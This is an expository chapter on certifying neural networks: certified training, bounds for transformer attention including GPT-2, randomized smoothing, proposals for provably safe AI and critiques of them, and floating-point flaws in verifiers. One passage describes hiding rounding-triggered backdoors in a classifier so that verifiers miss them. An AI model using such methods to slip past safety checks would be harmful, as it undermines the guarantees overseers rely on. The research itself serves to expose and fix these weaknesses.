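Networks trained with intervals often reach higher certified accuracy than networks trained with zonotopes or CROWN. This is surprising because zonotopes and CROWN are tighter relaxations, which might be expected to give a better training signal since they are closer to the true worst case. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović et al., 2022) attributes the result to two properties of the loss as a function of the weights, which it calls continuity and sensitivity.

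A single neuron shows both. Let z = x + b with x in [−1, 1], and let training adjust b, so that z lies between b − 1 and b + 1. For b just below 0, CROWN's area rule gives the lower line slope 0, and the lower bound on ReLU(z) is 0. For b at or just above 0, the rule gives it slope 1, and the bound drops to b − 1, or about −1. A tiny change in b therefore moves the bound by about 1, and the gradient on either side does not reflect this jump. The interval bound stays at 0 throughout.

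DeepZ has no such jump, but its lower bound is the quadratic (b² − 1)/2 for b between −1 and 1. A deep network composes such expressions layer after layer, and the loss can then curve so sharply that the gradient at the current weights is a poor guide to the effect of a training step. Jovanović and colleagues call this high sensitivity. Interval bounds depend on the weights in a much simpler way.

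If this explanation is right, smoothing the loss should help the tighter relaxations. Balauca and colleagues tested this in 2024 by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights, which removes jumps. With smoothing, training with tight relaxations produced better networks than the usual methods in many same-architecture comparisons. This is good evidence for the explanation, although one of their two methods needs a lot of computation.

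Interval training also gives the network weights that suit interval analysis. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite a result by Mao and colleagues that IBP training improves "propagation tightness", while training with other relaxations does not. Propagation tightness is roughly how closely the layer-by-layer box matches the best possible one.

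### The price in ordinary accuracy

A network that suits interval analysis is less free to fit its data. The certifiably trained CIFAR10 networks from the previous section, which all use MTL-IBP, have an ordinary accuracy of about 84% at a radius of 2/255 and 57% at 8/255, compared with more than 95% for ordinary networks. At the larger radius, certifying about 35% of images means losing almost 40 percentage points of ordinary accuracy.

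In 2023, Müller and colleagues reported that SABR reached about 63% certified accuracy and 79% ordinary accuracy at radius 2/255, and about 35% and 52%, respectively, at 8/255. The standard-width MTL-IBP networks of 2026 exceeded SABR by three percentage points in certified accuracy and four in ordinary accuracy at 2/255. At 8/255, they gained five points in ordinary accuracy but less than one in certified accuracy. Some of the gain may come from the long time limit used to verify the 2026 networks.

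The newest training methods use a teacher, a network of the same architecture that has already been adversarially trained. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, trains the student to bring the outputs of its last hidden layer closer to the teacher's, both at the adversarial input and across the student's interval bounds. De Palma reports that this significantly improves the trade-off between standard and certified accuracy, and that the students far surpass their teachers in certified robustness.

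Melis and colleagues use the teacher only in the adversarial part of the loss. Their method, AD-CERT, trains the student to give the same class probabilities on the attacked image as the teacher gives on the clean one, and adds the ordinary IBP loss. They prove that the adversarial part has the same gradient as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. In a common set-up, they found up to 5.4 percentage points more certified accuracy than with a method that copies hidden features.

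Networks are harder to rank by two accuracies than by one. For example, a network with 84% ordinary and 66% certified accuracy isn't simply better or worse than one with 88% and 60%. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses multi-objective optimisation to look for training settings that no alternative beats on both accuracies.

Architecture can matter as much as the loss. SortNet, published in 2022, replaces weighted sums with neurons whose output cannot change by more than the largest change in any input. An image is certified whenever its margin exceeds 2ε, so verification takes a single run of the network. SortNet certified about 40% of CIFAR10 images at 8/255, more than the MTL-IBP networks. At 2/255 it certified about 57%, compared with 66% for the best MTL-IBP network.

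### Attention layers and language models

Attention layers in transformers multiply uncertain numbers together, an added difficulty that training can reduce but not remove. For each token (a word or part of a word), an attention layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v, all vectors of length d. The score between tokens i and j is q_i·k_j/√d, and the output for token i is the sum of the values, weighted by the softmax of the scores. Both the scores and the output therefore need the linear bounds for products given earlier.

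For a sequence of 1,024 tokens, one attention layer of the smallest GPT-2 model computes about 800 million such products, and each one needs a relaxation if both of its factors can vary. Softmax then magnifies the uncertainty. If two tokens have scores of 0 ± 0.1, each weight lies between 0.45 and 0.55. With scores of 0 ± 1, the range is 0.12 to 0.88, and the bounds reveal little about which token the layer attends to.

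Recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, pose a similar problem. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) describes POPQORN, which uses planes to bound the products inside these networks, and Cert-RNN, which uses zonotopes to keep track of how variables depend on each other.

Shi and colleagues published the first verifier for transformers in 2020. It uses linear bounds for the products and softmax, and combines forward and backward propagation to limit the computation. They verified sentiment classifiers with up to three layers, in which one or two words' embeddings (the vectors that represent words) could move within a small ball. They also simplified layer normalisation by leaving out the division by the standard deviation, which is hard to bound. Many later benchmarks make similar changes. The competition's vision transformers, which have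 two or three layers with three attention heads each, use batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear map after training.

DeepT, by Bonaert and colleagues (2021), extends zonotopes to ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations. It adds a group of noise symbols that must satisfy a joint limit on their ℓp norm. If β lists a variable's coefficients for this group and γ its coefficients for the ordinary symbols, the variable ranges over

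centre ± (‖β‖_q + Σ|γ_i|), with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Bonaert and colleagues reported certified radii up to 28 times as large as those of earlier methods. They also certified classifiers against an attacker who can replace every word with any of its synonyms, which is a more natural perturbation than a small change to an embedding.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies these methods to GPT-2, a pretrained language model with 124 million parameters and 12 attention heads per layer. Its method, CPZ, uses polynomial zonotopes, which allow products of noise symbols and so can represent a query–key product without first making it linear. With vectors of length 768, a single attention score would have about 590,000 product terms, so CPZ computes bounds directly from the formula for the score, in about one second per sample.

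The experiments extend to the second layer of GPT-2 medium, whose vectors have length 1,024. They covered eight positions in each of five text samples. In the second layer, with perturbations of size 0.001, CPZ certified 47.9% of 480 queries and CROWN certified one (0.2%). CROWN beat plain intervals on small transformers but did worse than them on GPT-2, so results from small models can't simply be extrapolated to larger ones.

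These certificates cover only the attention in the first two layers. A bound on the next word would have to pass through the smaller model's remaining ten layers, and the bounds loosen at each. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also applies zonotopes to language models, using the CORA toolbox.

In the competition's safeNLP benchmark, a language model converts each sentence into a vector, and the verifier checks only a classifier with 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters. The input region is the smallest box containing the vectors of several rewordings of a sentence. α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 instances, but the results give no guarantee for rewordings whose vectors fall outside the box.

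### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing scales to much larger networks because it uses only their outputs. Cohen and colleagues gave the standard version in 2019. It turns any classifier f into a new classifier g, which returns the class that f chooses most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate of the input.

Suppose f chooses class A with probability at least p > ½ under this noise. Then g returns A for every input within an ℓ2 distance of

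R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The proof considers the classifier that loses probability fastest as the input moves, among all those that choose A with probability p. This turns out to be one that divides the space by a plane. Moving the input a distance r towards the plane reduces the probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r < R. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

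Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it by running f on many noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies and allowed a 0.1% chance that the estimated lower bound on p is too high. With these settings, the bound is at most 0.99993, even if f assigns every copy to class A, so the radius can't exceed 3.8σ. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 of about 25 million parameters, they certified 49% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. No deterministic relaxation comes close to this result for an ordinary architecture of that size.

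However, the guarantee applies to g rather than f, and g is usually less accurate on clean images because it has to classify them with noise added. The guarantee is also probabilistic. If each of 10,000 certificates has a 0.1% chance of error, up to ten may be false on average. Each prediction of g also requires many runs of f, which may be too slow for a system that has to react quickly.

The choice of norm also matters. *Position* (2025) points out that smoothing gives the same radius in every direction, whereas bound propagation can reflect that a network is more sensitive in some directions than in others. An ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so the largest ℓ∞ box inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 has radius 0.5/√150,528, which is about 0.0013, or a third of one grey level. For ℓ∞ properties of small networks, the methods in the earlier sections are usually better.

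### Guarantees for general AI systems

Some researchers want proofs to support much broader claims than robustness. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024), co-written by Reluplex co-developer Clark Barrett, proposes combining three components. A world model describes how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm rather than absolute.

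Andrew Dickson objected in an essay of the same year, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that a proof is about symbols, and that its conclusions hold in the physical world only as far as the model matches that world. The threats that worry people most, such as an engineered virus, involve biology and human behaviour that nobody can model in enough detail. Even a perfect model would need precise data about the starting conditions to make a prediction, and nobody can collect that data. He accepts that formal verification works well for some software and hardware, where engineers control the environment and can describe it exactly.

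The competition already includes small versions of what Dalrymple and colleagues propose. Each network in the cersyve benchmark combines a controller, the dynamics of the system it controls and a safety condition, and the property must hold throughout a bounded state space. The systems have two to six state variables. α,β-CROWN decided all 12 instances, proving the property in six and finding counterexamples in the other six.

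The quadrotor benchmark illustrates Dickson's first objection. It replaces the equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them, so that only ReLUs remain to be verified. A proof of stability therefore applies to an approximate model of the aircraft. Engineers can bound the difference between the model and a real quadrotor by measuring it or by adding an error term to the model, but there is no comparable way to bound the error of a model of society.

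Supporters can reply that the proof need not cover the large network. In one design that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss, a powerful system proposes actions, and a simpler component that humans can verify permits only those it can prove safe. This largely removes the scaling problem described in this section. But the safety argument then depends entirely on the world model and the specification, so the design doesn't resolve Dickson's main point. The programme looks feasible for narrow systems with known physics, but for a general assistant that talks to people, no one has yet written a specification that a verifier could use.

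Other researchers try to shorten proofs about networks by using mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside trained networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues used explanations of these algorithms to prove a lower bound on accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of several numbers and tried 102 proof strategies.

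The simplest proof runs the network on every possible input. With four numbers from 0 to 63, that means 64⁴, or about 16.8 million runs. A proof that uses the network's structure can be much shorter, for instance by showing that the attention layer always gives more weight to larger numbers and then bounding what the other parts can add. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was what they call structureless noise, small errors in the weights that follow no pattern. The proof has to allow for the worst case of each error, and these worst cases add up. Relaxation gaps accumulate through the layers of a network in much the same way.

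Later in 2024, Wu and colleagues applied the approach to networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine elements of a mathematical group. For the group of permutations of five objects, their proof ran three times as fast as checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. Explanations from earlier research gave no useful bound on accuracy, which suggests that attempting a proof is a demanding test of whether an explanation is complete.

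## Checking that the guarantee holds for the deployed network

Rounding, differences between machines or bugs in the verifier can make a "proved" answer wrong for the deployed network, even when the method is mathematically correct.

### How rounding breaks a true proof

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so between 2²⁴ (16,777,216) and 2²⁵ it can represent only even whole numbers.

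Suppose we add a second hidden layer to the small network. It adds a large constant B to each neuron, and the output subtracts it again:

h1 = ReLU(a1 + B), h2 = ReLU(a2 + B), y = h1 + h2 − 2B, with B = 16,777,218.

In exact arithmetic this is the same function as before, so its maximum is 2 and "y is at most 2.5" is true. When the program runs in 32-bit floating point at x = (1, 0), a1 and a2 are both 1. The sum a1 + B is 16,777,219, which is halfway between two numbers that the format can represent, and the standard rule for ties rounds it up to 16,777,220. The same happens to a2 + B, so the program outputs 4. It therefore violates the property, even though a proof of the property in exact arithmetic would be correct.

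*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested whether this happens on image classifiers. The experiments used a certifier that Tobler and colleagues developed and formally verified. It accepts an input if every margin exceeds L·ε, where L bounds how much the margin can change per unit of ℓ2 distance. Because the certifier is verified and computes in exact fractions, any false certificate must come from rounding in the network.

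On normally trained networks for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR10, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii, such as 0.3 for MNIST, a search over ordinary 8-bit images refuted none of the test images' certificates. With 16-bit arithmetic, the radii of the false certificates rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009, closer to the usual radii.

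Murray then added a constant of 10⁶ to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it at the output, much as in the example above. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. The search refuted 24 of those certificates. After similar changes, it refuted 204 certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR10 (7.9% of those issued). At 32 bits, rounding seems to be a minor concern for a network that its user trained normally, but a serious one for weights from an untrusted source.

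The verifier also makes rounding errors. Complete verifiers are especially vulnerable because they can prove properties that hold with almost no slack, where an error in the last digit can reverse the answer. Jia and Rinard exploited this weakness to obtain false certificates. Zombori and colleagues (2021) instead attacked the arithmetic inside mixed-integer solvers. They built networks in which a small number is lost to rounding when it is added to a very large one, so the solver misses the behaviour that the small number triggers.

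### One network, many programs

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two guarantees. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's output in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program can produce. One input can produce several outputs because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. Libraries choose that order according to the hardware and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together), and on some systems it varies from run to run.

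Let ω = 2⁵³. In 64-bit arithmetic, ω + 1 rounds to ω, while ω + 2 is exact. Consider the sum

1 + 1 + ω − ω.

Evaluated from left to right, this gives 2, then ω + 2, then 2, which is the exact answer. A program that computes 1 + ω first gets ω, adds the other 1 and gets ω again, and ends with 0. Interval analysis that adds from left to right returns [2, 2], even if it rounds every bound outwards, because every step is exact. This interval contains the exact answer but does not contain the 0 that the other program outputs. With outward rounding, an analysis that follows the other program's order would return [0, 4], which contains both.

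Szász and colleagues prove that this is a general limitation. Interval analysis with outward rounding always contains the exact value, but if the deployed program may add numbers in any order, there are always inputs and orders for which the interval misses a possible output. The lower bound holds for the program if the analysis uses the order of additions that gives the smallest floating-point result, and the upper bound holds if it uses the order that gives the largest. Sorting the numbers by size doesn't reliably find the smallest result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard. The results also apply to DeepPoly, CROWN and zonotopes, which all reduce to some form of interval arithmetic when they add constants. If the program's order is fixed and known, the verifier can use the same order.

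To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues hid backdoors in an MNIST classifier. Each backdoor contains a neuron that computes a sum like the one above and changes the predictions if the result shows a particular precision or order of additions. Accuracy is 98.11% when the backdoor is inactive and 0.11% when it is active. They ran eight verifiers on the first 100 test images:

| What activates the backdoor | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | DeepPoly, DeepZ, RefinePoly, RefineZono |
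|---|---|---|
| Precision | missed | missed |
| Order of additions, easy | found | found |
| Order of additions, harder | missed | found |
| Order of additions, hardest | missed | missed |

MIPVerify uses mixed-integer programming, and MN-BaB uses branch and bound. RefinePoly and RefineZono add mixed-integer programming to DeepPoly and DeepZ. Szász and colleagues attribute the successes in the third row to luck, since wider intervals or a different order of operations inside the verifier may happen to cover the bad output.

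Whether the easy backdoor is active can depend on the batch size. With the PyTorch library on a GPU, it was active when the network processed one image at a time and inactive with batches of ten. Computing its sum exactly also activates it, so even a verifier that considers only exact arithmetic should find it. The hardest backdoor stayed inactive in all eight set-ups that Szász and colleagues tried. Missing it counts as a failure only if the deployed program could add the terms in any order.

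Most of the "missed" entries don't contradict the verifiers' guarantees, because the exact network is robust. The 32-bit run of β-CROWN appears to be an exception. The backdoor used in that run was active at higher precision, where the sum equals its exact value, so it is also active in the exact network.

### Programming errors

Bugs are harder to find in verifiers than in most software because nobody knows the right answer to a hard instance. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of the vision transformer benchmark. No tool found a counterexample to contradict it, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. ACT reported 200 proofs out of 200 on the same benchmark in 2026.

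In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) deal with the missing answers by planting counterexamples. For half of the images in a data set, they choose a random point inside the region, well away from the centre, and a random wrong class. They train the network to give that class at that point, while using adversarial training to make it robust everywhere else so that ordinary attacks won't find the planted point.

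The two aims conflict, so the training needs two adjustments. At the planted counterexample, the wrong class should score only slightly higher than the correct one, since a large margin would make the counterexample easier for attacks to find. The network also trains on perturbations from several recent rounds, because training on the newest ones alone tends to undo earlier progress. After training, any instance whose counterexample a stronger attack can find is removed. The set also includes images with no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every property in it is false.

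Zhou and colleagues built a set of 26 networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, with 206 hidden counterexamples. A verifier that reports a proof for any of those 206 instances has a bug. The set exposed bugs in three well-established tools, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. If a verifier reports no false proofs, that is weaker evidence, since it only rules out bugs that these networks trigger.

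The SAT ReLU benchmark in the competition also has known answers. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built it from 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas, with a translation into networks like the one in the NP-completeness proof. These are all the penalised answers in the regular track in 2026, from the results of Ladner and colleagues:

| Tool | Penalised answers | Benchmarks |
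|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP 54, malware 2, ACAS Xu 1, cersyve 1 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | sheared digits 7, ACAS Xu 3 |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five tools had none. The counts include missing or invalid counterexamples, so they are not counts of false proofs. Agate's developer blames a late bug that corrupted the tool's counterexamples. The results fit this explanation, since the judges accepted 254 of Agate's proofs but none of its counterexamples.

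NeuralSAT's 86 penalties on safeNLP are harder to interpret. NeuralSAT correctly proved 390 of the benchmark's 418 true properties, so at most 28 penalties can be for the true ones. At least 58 are for false properties, where NeuralSAT either reported a proof or gave an unusable counterexample. The published totals don't separate these two errors, although a false proof would be much more serious for a user.

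According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), the scoring program penalised NeuralSAT and CORA on instances they had identified correctly, because they wrote their results in a slightly different format from the one expected.

Errors can also arise when a tool misreads the property. The first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's format for properties, had no precise syntax and no standard parser, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted subtly different files. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and shared parsers.

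### When a counterexample counts

Rounding also makes it hard to judge counterexamples. Competitions before 2026 accepted a counterexample if it broke the constraints by no more than a fixed tolerance. On the original small network, "y is at most 2" is true. But with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ on the inputs, x = (1.000001, 0) counts as inside the input region, and its output is 2.000002. A tool that correctly proved the property would then receive a penalty. This is most likely to happen with methods that prove properties with little slack.

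Since 2026, the input must lie inside the stated region exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, and compare the output with the property. There are two ways to earn full points:

- If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that reported a proof receives a penalty.
- If the output breaks the property only when the organisers allow an error of 10⁻⁴, the counterexample still earns full points but can't be used against a proof.

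Two contradictory answers can therefore both earn 10 points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because the reference run also rounds. For the network with B = 16,777,218, a 32-bit reference run on the input (1, 0), which lies inside the region, would output 4. Under the 2026 rule this is a correct counterexample to "y is at most 2.5", so a verifier that correctly proved the property of the exact function would lose 150 points. The fixed version makes the judgement reproducible, but a borderline case might be judged differently with another version or on another machine.

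### Remedies and what they cost

Outward rounding, which DeepZ and PyRAT use, keeps the verifier's bounds sound despite rounding errors in its own arithmetic. Each operation widens the bounds slightly, and the widening can add up over many layers. Murray tested GPUPoly, the GPU version of DeepPoly, as distributed in the ERAN toolbox. At 32 bits, it certified almost nothing on four of five image networks. PyRAT's developers now claim floating-point soundness only for runs on a CPU. As the order-of-additions example shows, outward rounding covers the deployed program only if the verifier performs its operations in the same order and at the same precision as that program.

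Another approach bounds the effect of rounding separately. Let D be the most that rounding can change a margin anywhere in the region. Moving from x to a nearby x′ lowers the exact margin by at most L·ε, and rounding can distort the computed margin by up to D at each of the two points. The deployed program therefore keeps its prediction if

computed margin at x > L·ε + 2D.

To find D, a certifier can use a standard result of numerical analysis. Adding n numbers in any order causes an error of at most about n·u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit arithmetic. This bound is looser than one found by searching for the worst order, but it avoids that search. The large constants in a manipulated network make the sum of absolute values, and therefore D, so large that the certifier refuses the certificate.

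Murray developed a certifier of this kind, which also checks that no number becomes too large for the format. It rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted, and it takes milliseconds per image on a CPU. The extra requirement reduced certified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR10, where measuring the network at 64 bits recovered most of the loss. The certifier handles only fully connected networks and ℓ2 regions. Lipschitz bounds also tend to be very loose unless training has kept them small, as the comparison with SDP-CROWN showed.

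Solvers for linear and mixed-integer programs need a different correction. A solver may return multipliers that are slightly off, but any multipliers give a valid bound if the verifier accounts for what fails to cancel. In the small network's proof that y ≤ 3, the equation for z1 had the multiplier ½. Suppose the solver returns 0.499 instead. Then

y ≤ 2 + 0.001·z1 + 0.999·x1 − 0.001·x2 ≤ 3.002.

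Recomputing this last line with outward rounding gives a sound bound even if the solver is unsound. The coefficients in the network's encoding must also be rounded so that the constraints still admit every real behaviour. A mixed-integer proof needs the bound recomputed for every case that the solver discards, but standard solvers may not report the multipliers for all of them.

A verifier can also write down its proof so that a separate program can check it. For branch and bound, the checker needs to confirm three things:

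- The cases together cover the whole region.
- The multipliers in each case give a bound that satisfies the property.
- Every hidden-layer bound that the proof uses has a proof of its own.

The checker never has to search, so it can be short, use exact fractions and work without knowledge of how the verifier found the proof. Storage may be the main obstacle. One of the quadrotor proofs described earlier took 1.5 billion cases, and at one kilobyte per case it would fill 1.5 terabytes. Zhou and colleagues point out that the proof-producing verifiers they know of are tied to a particular base verifier. Ladner and colleagues say that a long-term goal of the competition is to require proofs for "unsat" answers.

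A formally verified certifier goes further, since a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument) confirms that the certifier itself is correct. Tobler and colleagues' certifier has such a proof, but the proof concerns exact arithmetic, so the certifier still issued the false certificates in Murray's experiments. Murray's theory includes rounding, and the proof assistant Rocq has checked it, apart from some standard facts about matrix norms that it takes as axioms. But the experiments used a separate Python implementation, which nobody has formally verified. Because exact fractions are slow, Murray computed the matrix norms in 64-bit arithmetic and tracked the rounding errors, which was orders of magnitude faster.

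Verifying the deployed code itself would be more direct, but in Manino and colleagues' experiments, general software verifiers gave correct verdicts on only 11% of the neural network programs. It may be easier to change the deployed program so that it uses a fixed order of additions and a fixed precision, which leaves the verifier only one computation to check. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled integers. Integers have the same sum in any order, provided that they don't overflow.

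### What the property leaves out

Even if the deployed classifier is robust within 2/255 of 66% of its test images, the proofs cover only those images and their small neighbourhoods. They don't cover new photographs, or test images retaken after the camera has turned or the light has changed.

A user can run the verifier on each new image without knowing the correct label. A certificate then guarantees that small changes to the image would not change the prediction, but a wrong prediction can be just as stable as a correct one.

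Properties that sound closer to real use also need careful reading. The MetaRoom benchmark concerns a robot's camera moving through a room, but only by tiny amounts, such as 10⁻⁵ metres or 0.00025 degrees. The sheared-digits benchmark covers only the distortions that a trained image generator can produce. In the object-detection benchmark (yolo), the property holds if at least one predicted box still identifies the object, which may not be enough for a car that has to locate the object.

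Sometimes the verified network isn't the one in use. The computer-systems benchmark includes learned indexes, which predict where a database stores a record. The original design uses several networks and a switch that chooses between them. The switch was hard to verify, so the benchmark's designers trained one larger network to replace them all. A proof about the larger network doesn't apply to the original design.

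The cersyve benchmark comes closer to its purpose. Its properties require that no state the network marks as safe breaks the safety constraint, and that the next state from any state marked as safe is also marked as safe. Together, these requirements imply that a system that starts in a marked state stays safe at every later step. If the model of the system's motion is right, this covers the whole operation instead of a sample of situations.

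### A checklist for someone handed a certificate

1. Compare the certified file with the deployed one, for example by checksum. Compressing the weights to fewer bits, pruning them or retraining creates a new network that needs a new proof.

2. Convert the region into the units of the real input. If preprocessing divides pixel values by 0.25, a radius of 8/255 on the network's input is only 2/255 on the image.

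3. Run the network on at least one input from the region and evaluate the property by hand. This catches reversed inequalities and outputs in the wrong order. If the region contains no inputs at all, every property is true of it.

4. Find out what the tool means by "proved". SobolBox reports proofs based on sampling, and NNV has a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

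5. Compare the proved margin with the effect of rounding. Running the network at 32 and 64 bits on many inputs gives a rough idea of its size, though not an upper bound. If the two are similar, treat the property as undecided.

6. Record the precision, library, hardware and batch size of the deployed program, and check whether the proof allows for them. Some GPU settings use fewer digits for matrix products than the stated format suggests.

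7. If the weights come from someone else, look for very large values that cancel each other. Ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal them.

8. Attack the deployed program itself within the region. It is also worth sampling inputs and checking that every hidden neuron stays within the verifier's bounds, as ACT does to detect its own errors. A value well outside them points to a bug.

9. Ask for a proof that a separate program can check. If there is none, run a second verifier that shares as little code as possible with the first. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN, for instance, both use auto_LiRPA, so a bug in that library could affect both.

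10. List the failures that would cause harm in use, and mark those that the property rules out. The others need different evidence, such as field tests or a monitor that can override the network.
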